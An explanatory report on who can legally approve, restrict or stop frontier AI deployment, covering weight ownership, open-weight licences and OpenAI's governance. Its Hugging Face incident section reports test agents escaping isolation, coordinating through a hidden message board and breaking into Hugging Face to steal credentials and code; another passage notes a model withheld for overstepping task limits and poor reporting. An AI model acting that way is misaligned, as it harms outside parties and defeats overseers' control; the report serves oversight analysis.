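# Who Has the Legal Authority to Approve, Restrict or Stop the Deployment of a Frontier AI Model

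## What it means to have authority over a model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier" model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Authority over such a model means a legally recognised say in what its developer or anyone else does with it. The company that trained the model, its directors and investors, the cloud firms that run it, large customers and governments can all have such a say at the same time. A party with a right over one use of a model often has no say over another use.

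Physically, a model is a computer file. It holds the model's weights, numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly published models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while copying the finished file costs very little.

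### Five acts that "deployment" can mean

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that developed it, before or without offering it to anyone else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that these internal uses also affect the public, because they help determine which models the company releases later and how soon. Yet many legal duties apply only to release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Whether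 the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

Most people use frontier models through hosted access. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud host controls, and users send requests over the internet through a chat application or an interface that their own software can call. Some developers also let customers adapt a hosted model without giving them the weights. The host keeps a good deal of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the host's powers as monitoring and capping use, investigating abuse, cutting off users, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model.

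A cloud company that receives a model's weights can serve the model to its own customers, who may not notice any difference from access hosted by the developer. Amazon's Bedrock service works this way. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Amazon keeps a separate account for each model provider in each region, copies the provider's software into it, and gives the provider no access to the account. A developer that wanted its model removed would therefore have to rely on Amazon and on any removal terms in their contract. The purpose of sharing the model can also matter, because under SB 53 a developer that gives a third party a model mainly for development or evaluation has not deployed it.

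Open-weight release puts a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, run and alter. A licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer can no longer see who is complying or keep its safeguards in place. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing power. They use it to argue for restricting access to the strongest models, but they also acknowledge that open weights let people run models privately on their own machines, allow independent auditing, and reduce dependence on a few companies.

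The remaining act is withdrawal, which means ending a use that the developer has already allowed. The operator of a hosted model can easily do this by shutting the system down for everyone or revoking one customer's access. Published weights can't be withdrawn this way because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, people who have downloaded them can copy, modify and redistribute the model where its developer can't see. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can still find a saved or reposted copy.

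Any power to stop an open-weight release has to be used before publication, because an order issued even a day later can bind the developer but cannot undo the release. An order against a hosted model can still take effect months after launch, but a developer that stops serving the model to the public may go on using it internally unless the order covers that as well.

### Four sources of authority, and how much each one gives

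Authority over a model can come from title, company law, contract or public law.

Title is legally recognised ownership, as distinct from possession of a copy. A company that stores furniture in a rented warehouse still owns the furniture. A developer that stores weights on a cloud company's servers would like to claim the same, but the law on owning a file of numbers is less settled than the law on owning physical goods. Company law determines who may decide on the company's behalf. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to delay or halt a release. Contract creates rights between the parties that agree to it, such as a cloud firm's right to serve a model until a fixed date. Public law consists of statutes, regulations and government orders, and it binds developers whether or not they agree to it. SB 53, for instance, requires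 a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model.

The source of someone's authority does not settle how much they can do with it. The strongest power over a release is usually the power to approve, which means an act cannot go ahead until the holder agrees. The US Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to seek a licence for specified exports of two Claude models (Spencer Fane, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, 2026).

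If an authority can only block a model, deploying it is lawful until the authority forbids or halts it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would create a power to block. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. When an official is slow or undecided, a model that needs approval stays off the market, but one that the official can only block stays in use.

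A power to compel lets its holder make an unwilling developer supply or change a model. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US statute, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. It is much less clear whether the Act could be used to make a developer remove a safeguard.

A right to be informed is weaker than the power to approve, restrict or stop a deployment. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must review the reports it receives, but the reporting rules give it no power to take the model out of service.

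Last, a person may have only physical control, meaning they can run, copy or delete the weights but have no right to do so. A thief would be in this position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies might not withstand sophisticated attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards and run the model, and the developer could enforce its title to the weights only if it found the thief.

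### The default rule in the United States

No general US statute requires a licence to deploy an AI model, so a developer may deploy one unless a specific law, a contract or one of its own binding rules forbids it. By contrast, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Congress could choose a similar system for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats such "approval regulation" as something lawmakers have yet to draft, and examines how courts might rule on it, including under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

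The rule has not changed despite recent federal activity. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recorded that no federal legislation had set up broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the section creating this review does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Bills in Congress would require testing before deployment and create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam reported in November, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), that none had become law. The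 accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview because the government asked it to, and launched it broadly only after the administration had reportedly given a "green light". The Center for American Progress concludes that this formalised a practice of government approval. But a request is not a legal prohibition, and the Center does not identify a rule that OpenAI would have broken by going ahead.

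A company may still face considerable pressure to comply with such a request. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a senior White House AI official has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato objects that no specific statute or fixed set of criteria limits when the executive may pull a model from the market, and that a company cannot challenge such a decision in court. The last claim is too broad, because the available remedies depend on which statute the government invokes. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider the threat of export controls as well as the default rule.

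### Developer or user: who should have the last word

People also dispute whether authority should lie with the developer or with the deployer, as regulators often call the organisation that puts the model into use and is responsible for the results. Wang (2026) compares the two in *Final Authority in AI Governance*.

The case for giving the developer authority is that it runs the tests, is usually the first to see a dangerous ability emerge, and can hold a model back before anyone else has it. A hospital or bank that rents access has no reliable way to notice in time that a new model would help someone build a biological weapon.

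The case for giving the user authority starts from ordinary decisions. Suppose an AI agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm. Whether it should depends on whether the firm is an approved recipient, which account the agent is using and how sensitive the matter is. The organisation using the agent knows these things and the developer does not. The organisation will also have to explain itself to a client or a regulator if the transfer goes wrong. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

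One objection is that some organisations will govern their AI badly, whereas a developer can apply the same rules to everyone. Wang replies that uniform rules can set a minimum but cannot determine whether a particular bank's transfer has gone through that bank's own approval chain. Wang concludes that the developer or another "upstream" authority should decide whether to release a model or give it dangerous tools, while the organisation taking a particular action should decide whether that action may go ahead. Where both kinds of risk are serious, both should have to agree.

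The division is sensible, though Wang favours a governance scheme built around it and concedes that closeness to the scheme may have biased the analysis. It also leaves open the harder question of whether "upstream" means the company or a government with authority over the company. Wang presents Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the clearest advocate of developer authority. Yet Amodei (2026) calls for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that under his proposal the government could block models it deems unsafe, which would allow it to overrule the developer.

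Where the weights are held limits what both the developer and the organisation using the model can do. A developer that hosts a model can cut off a customer, rightly or wrongly, and the customer's remedy is a claim under the contract. An organisation running downloaded weights can continue using them without the developer's approval.

### Five questions to ask of any model

Authority over a model is authority over specific acts, so it helps to start with one, such as the open-weight release of a named model next month. The next step is to ask who has authority over that act, starting with the parties closest to the model's weights file and moving to those further removed.

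1. **Who owns the model?** The answer identifies whose permission others need to use or copy it, if the law recognises an owner at all.
2. **Who decides inside the company?** An executive may have the power to approve a release while a board or committee has the power to block it.
3. **Who else has contract rights?** Investors, cloud hosts, licensees and customers may be able to insist on a use, forbid one, or only claim damages afterwards.
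4. **Which governments can intervene?** This depends on where the developer, the servers and the users are, and on whether the relevant law gives officials a power to approve, to block or to compel, or only a right to be informed.
5. **Who must act on an adverse finding?** An evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests a model, may find it dangerous, and an auditor, which checks whether a developer keeps to its own rules or to the law, may find a breach. The September accord leans heavily on such assessments, AP reports. A finding will stop a release only if someone with the power to stop it acts, and the developer may be free to do nothing unless a law, a contract or an internal rule makes acting a duty.

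## Who owns the weights

A company that trains a frontier model can usually claim the weights as a trade secret as long as it keeps them secret. Its claims under copyright, patent and database law are much weaker, and once it publishes the weights, it may have no ownership rights left in them.

No US statute creates a right in an AI system as a whole. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to US law by the firm Sidley Austin, matches each part of a system to a different kind of protection. Copyright can cover code that people wrote, a patent can cover some training methods, trade secret law can cover weights and datasets, and a trade mark can cover the product's name. Anyone trying to establish title therefore has to ask, for each part, whether the law recognises a right in it and how the company came to own that right. The weights matter most, because the software that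 runs them is easy to replace.

### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal statute, defines the owner of a trade secret as whoever holds "rightful legal or equitable title to, or license in," it. Legal title is formal ownership, which a company acquires, for example, when an engineer signs over her rights. Equitable title is a claim that a court would enforce despite missing paperwork, for instance if the engineer promised to sign but never did. A cloud firm that only stores the weights has neither kind of title. Because the definition includes licensees, a company such as Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's models, may also be able to sue someone who steals the weights.

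To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Frontier weights should easily meet the value requirement because they are so expensive to produce. Chambers lists secrecy measures such as encryption, tiered access, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, staff training and confidentiality agreements. A developer trying to prove title would therefore need its security records as well as its contracts. If it had left the weights on an open server, a court might find that they were not a trade secret.

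An owner can ask a court to stop someone who has improperly taken, used or disclosed the weights, and to award damages. The owner can't stop a rival from independently training an equally good model, or from learning how a product works by studying it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites research that used a closed model's outputs to recover the exact values of some of its layers.

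A developer can offer hosted access to a model and keep its weights secret, because customers never receive them. Publishing the weights ends their secrecy. A leak can also end it if the file spreads widely enough, although the developer could still sue whoever leaked it.

### Copyright

Copyright would give developers a right they could enforce even after publishing a model's weights, including against people who never agreed to a contract. But Henderson of Princeton and Lemley of Stanford argue that in most cases neither weights nor outputs are likely to qualify for copyright.

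Their main reason is that US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office holds that a human must have had creative control over a work and actually formed its expressive elements. It likens someone who prompts an image generator to a client giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the people who train a model are in much the same position as the prompter, because they choose the data and the training method but an algorithm sets the billions of individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley add that copyright does not extend to procedures, systems or methods of operation, and that weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

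Compiled software is the obvious counterexample. Since the 1980s US courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't readily read it. Someone who downloads a model copies the weights exactly, as a software pirate copies a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas training doesn't translate a text that someone wrote into weights. This distinction is convincing for a model as a whole, but less so for the few behaviours that researchers can adjust by editing a model directly. A developer might have a better claim to those edits.

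A developer could also argue that its weights are a compilation of the training data. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and collecting whatever is available on the internet would not qualify. The argument would also be risky, because it would support the many authors and publishers who are suing developers on the theory that models contain copies of their work.

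As of mid-2026, according to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights. The closest authority is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which the courts refused copyright for a picture whose maker had named an AI system as its author. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. That left in place the rule that a work needs a human author, but a developer could try to distinguish its case by pointing to the choices its engineers made. Whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech is a separate question that may depend on a different degree of human control.

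### Patents and the EU database right

Model weights are unlikely to be patentable in the US because numerical values alone don't fit any category of invention that the law covers. A training method can qualify if it improves how a computer or model works, but the federal appeals court for patents held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying standard machine learning to a new field is not enough.

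A patent on a training method would bind even a rival that discovered the method independently, which trade secret law can't do. In exchange, the applicant has to publish enough detail for a skilled reader to carry out the invention. Developers commonly patent selected techniques and keep their weights and training data secret.

The EU also has a database right that the United States lacks. A 1996 directive protects substantial investment in a database, whether or not the database is creative. For 15 years, its maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on a legal blog, argues that this right could cover weights.

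EU law defines a database as a collection of independent, systematically arranged items that users can access individually. A single weight means nothing to a human reader, but the EU's Court of Justice has read the definition broadly enough to include a topographical map. The post concludes that a file of weights could qualify too.

The investment test is harder to meet. The Court of Justice counts money spent on finding and collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating material, and training appears to create the weights. The post suggests that training instead organises information already in the data, but this is hard to reconcile with the purpose of training, which is to calculate new numbers. Even if the argument succeeded, it would help only makers based in the EU, such as France's Mistral, and not US companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

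### How the rights reach the company

The people who build a model may initially own some of the rights in it, so a company needs to show how it acquired them. Under US copyright law, an employer is the author of code that employees write as part of their jobs. A contractor normally keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. Patent rights begin with the inventor, even if the inventor is an employee, so companies require staff to assign their inventions in advance. Employment and contractor agreements usually also assign trade secrets and require the signer to keep them confidential.

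The wording of an assignment agreement can decide who owns an invention. In *Stanford v. Roche*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2011, a researcher had promised to assign his inventions to Stanford University. He later signed a private company's form stating that he did "hereby assign" his inventions to the company. The company's form prevailed because it transferred the rights immediately, while Stanford had only a promise.

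These agreements can transfer only rights that exist. If the law recognises no copyright in weights, an engineer has none to assign. A company that builds on someone else's model also has to check the terms on which it received that model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that made some of its smaller models by further training other companies' models. The resulting models are subject to both the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, and the licence terms of the original model.

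### What an owner may do

An owner of secret weights can keep others from using them, license them on conditions, sell them or pledge them as security for a loan. If a buyer purchases all the shares of the company that owns the weights, the company still owns them. A buyer that wants only the model needs a contract assigning each right separately. It also needs the seller to delete its copies or keep them confidential, since the seller could otherwise end the weights' secrecy by disclosing them.

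A developer's insolvency does not necessarily end other companies' rights to use its model. The US Bankruptcy Code treats trade secrets as intellectual property. If a bankrupt owner's trustee rejects a licence to intellectual property, the licensee can generally keep its existing rights for the rest of the term, as long as it keeps paying. A licensee that already has the weights may therefore be able to keep running the model after its developer goes bankrupt.

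Owning a model's weights does not give the owner a right to deploy the model in breach of a statute or a government order. Anthropic owned its Claude models but was still subject to the export-licence requirement of June 2026, which treated the models as controlled technology. Ownership also does not override other people's property rights, including any copyright in the training material.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

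A British case tested whether copyright owners could use their rights against a model's weights. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on millions of pictures, including Getty's. Stability did not deny copying them. But UK copyright law applies only to acts in the UK, and Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers abroad. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that this left Getty little option but to drop its claim over training. Getty also dropped a claim over the images the model produced, after Stability agreed to block the disputed prompts. The court therefore never decided whether training a model on copyrighted work without a licence infringes copyright, as University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out.

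Getty's remaining claim was secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stability had done this by making Stable Diffusion's weights available for download in the UK. In its judgment of 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so weights could be an article. However, the judge, Joanna Smith, found that they were not an infringing copy because "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

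Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the original work. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who gave permission said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still called it a current appeal on 23 November.

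The judgment concerns infringement and does not establish who owns Stable Diffusion's weights, or whether anyone does. Ownership would depend on other provisions of UK law, including one that treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. That provision might give a British developer a better claim to copyright than an American developer would have.

The appeal could still affect what owners may do with their weights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brought weights into the UK, because the web version runs on servers abroad. If Getty wins, a copyright owner might be able to block an open-weight release in the UK while the developer kept offering hosted access to the same model there.

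### What an open-weight licence permits

Most developers that publish weights attach a licence. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences, which allow nearly any use. Only 21% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model.

The most common licence was Apache 2.0, which covered 223 of the 500 models. The Apache Software Foundation wrote it for ordinary software. It gives everyone a perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute the work, including for profit. It also grants a licence to relevant patents, which ends for any user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. Anyone who passes the work on must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any changed files. The licence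 gives no general right to use the developer's trade marks. It does not ban harmful uses, and the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not allow them to exclude particular fields of use.

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has also published a usage policy that restricts their use. Chae and colleagues found that neither the models' documentation nor their licences mentioned this policy. A user accused of breaking it could answer that Alibaba had already given permission under Apache 2.0 without that condition. Alibaba could not withdraw that permission by announcing stricter rules later, because it is irrevocable. It could release its next model under a different licence, but models already released would keep their original terms.

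If copyright does not protect weights at all, the user's position is stronger still, because Alibaba would have no copyright to enforce and the user would not have needed its permission to copy the file.

### Can a developer enforce limits on use?

Some developers write their own licences so that they can forbid particular uses. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy that bans uses such as terrorism and the unlicensed practice of medicine. People who download Llama from the official source must click to accept the terms, and US courts generally enforce agreements made this way.

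A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly upload copies of open models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may have no agreement with Meta. Ordinary open-source licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright. Copying the software without permission is infringement, and permission depends on following the licence's conditions. If there is no copyright in the weights, a developer can't bring an infringement claim against people who never agreed to the licence.

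Even a claim against someone who did accept the terms could fail. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright, and US appeals courts disagree about which claims it overrides. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the most vulnerable. They think bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, are more likely to survive because they protect privacy or safety and have less to do with copying. As of 2025 they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms.

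Chae and colleagues propose licences written specifically for open-weight models, with the usage policy built in. Such a licence would prevent the contradiction in Qwen's terms but would still not bind anyone who got the model from someone else. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. Their approach looks more likely to work because a statute applies to everyone in its jurisdiction, whether or not they have accepted a licence, though someone would still have to detect violations.

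### After publication

An owner can quickly lose control of a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests to remove unofficial copies of the model online. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. Anyone contesting such a request can question whether Meta has a copyright in the weights at all.

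In January 2024, a developer used OpenAI's hosted model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, who was running for president. OpenAI banned the developer's account for violating its usage policies. It did not need to prove it owned the weights or go to court, because the model was running on servers it controlled.

The owner of a published model can stop distributing it, put stricter terms on the next version, protect its trade marks and sue people who broke a licence they had accepted. It can also warn users of a danger and offer them a safer version, but it has no practical way to make them all switch.

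## Who inside the company can approve or stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the authority to decide what a company does with its model starts with the board of directors. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state.

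Boards leave most decisions to executives. A chief executive who approves a release uses authority delegated by the board, which can attach conditions to that authority, overrule a particular decision or dismiss the executive. Stockholders elect the directors but normally can't order them to release or withhold a product. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can object, but can stop the release only if someone with authority has given them that power.

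### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the charter. Directors of an ordinary company can also hold back a dangerous model, on the grounds that a disaster would hurt the business. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to give up profit for the public benefit, because they don't have to show that stockholders will eventually gain.

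Directors also have wide discretion. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out that the board decides how to weigh the competing interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. Delaware law protects how the board weighs these interests if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the decision. Directors who considered a model's risks carefully and then released it would be hard to challenge.

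Stockholders can sue over the balancing only if they together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. The OpenAI nonprofit owns about a quarter of the for-profit company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, values that stake at close to $200 billion, so a 2% holding would be worth roughly $16 billion. Once a company is listed on a national stock exchange, however, stockholders with $2 million of shares can sue. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, which would allow many more investors to bring a case. Members of the public, whom the company has promised to benefit, can't sue under these provisions.

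Stockholders can also sue directors who fail to oversee a serious risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of an ice cream maker to proceed after a listeria outbreak killed three people, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. A stockholder in an AI developer could make a similar argument about dangerous models. Stockholders in such cases usually seek money after the harm has happened, so the threat of a suit pressures a board to monitor risks but doesn't give anyone a quick way to halt a release.

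### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, still controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change because both have legal responsibilities towards charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments about who would control the company and its safety decisions.

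OpenAI set out its commitments to California in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, its board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or sell material assets.

On most business questions, the company's directors balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security questions, the charter requires them to disregard stockholders' financial interests and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This removes one reason for releasing a risky model but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. A director who sincerely believed that an early release would help humanity could still vote for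 it.

The nonprofit's board also has a Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum, a contract between the nonprofit and the company is to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The memorandum also lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without that power, an executive could answer the committee's objection by showing that the model had passed the company's tests.

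A Delaware board can't freely give outsiders its authority. But since 2024 the state's law has expressly allowed a company to agree with a stockholder to get another body's consent before taking certain actions. The nonprofit is a stockholder, so the committee's contractual right probably has a sound legal basis.

California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut to the nonprofit's own power to appoint directors. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under it, so California could sue if OpenAI abolished the committee or defied its order to halt a release. The attorneys general have no vote on individual models, however, and the memorandum would not let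 California's block a dangerous model that the committee had allowed.

### Who signs off at OpenAI

Management makes the first decision about a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

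The framework has two risk thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

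It remains unclear whether every release needs the committee's consent. An approval right would normally require it, but the framework refers only to oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, says safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The contract between the nonprofit and the company should settle this, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had revealed nothing about its terms as of September.

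The best evidence of how the committee works comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions before "final review" had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee evidently examines models before release and can slow them down. But these were requests that the company accepted, and the public doesn't know which models they concerned or why the committee wanted more time. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when executives want to release a model and the committee objects.

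OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that formal power would be enough to stop a release. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back under a mostly new board. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. A committee that halted a valuable release might face similar pressure from staff and investors, although they would accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than the loss of a chief executive.

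### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's technical report, an independent investigation and press reports. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

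OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests:

- **12 May:** The agents began using an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed it that month but did not understand its significance.
- **27 June:** Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
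- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI only later realised that its own models were responsible, and disclosed this on 21 July.

All this happened before OpenAI had released the models, so a power to halt releases would have come too late. The committee's approval right is broader, because its remit includes safety practices in model development. But the committee can use that right only if it knows there is something to decide. The memorandum entitles the committee's chair to the information that the company's own directors receive, so if managers don't tell the company's board about a problem, the chair may not hear about it either. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident.

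Afterwards, on 7 August, management paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, was also on hold. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

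OpenAI has since moved its safety checks earlier. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before outside release. A review at the research stage could catch the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. It would give the committee more control only if its members received the results in time to act.

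### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its tasks or for reporting its work to users. CBS attributes the decision to the company and doesn't say who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, management would have made the decision, but the committee could also have required it.

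The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons. Outsiders don't know who made it, so they can't count it as a use of the committee's power.

### Is the committee independent enough?

The coalition Not For Private Gain also said in September that it had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they depend heavily on what the company's employees choose to show them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

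The nonprofit could fix the staffing problem itself. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But most of that board's members would be making demands on a company they also direct.

When the coalition wrote its report, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second. On 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there and later advised the US government. *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. After his appointment, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report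 Card*, a critics' website.

Christiano has expertise that a part-time committee badly needs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano also urged the public to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

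For now outsiders can verify very little, partly because OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", the phrase that determines when directors must ignore profit and when the committee has a say. The phrase clearly covers the release of a model that can attack computer networks. It is less clear whether it covers a contract with the Pentagon, or a training method that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If management can classify such decisions as ordinary business, it can keep them from the committee.

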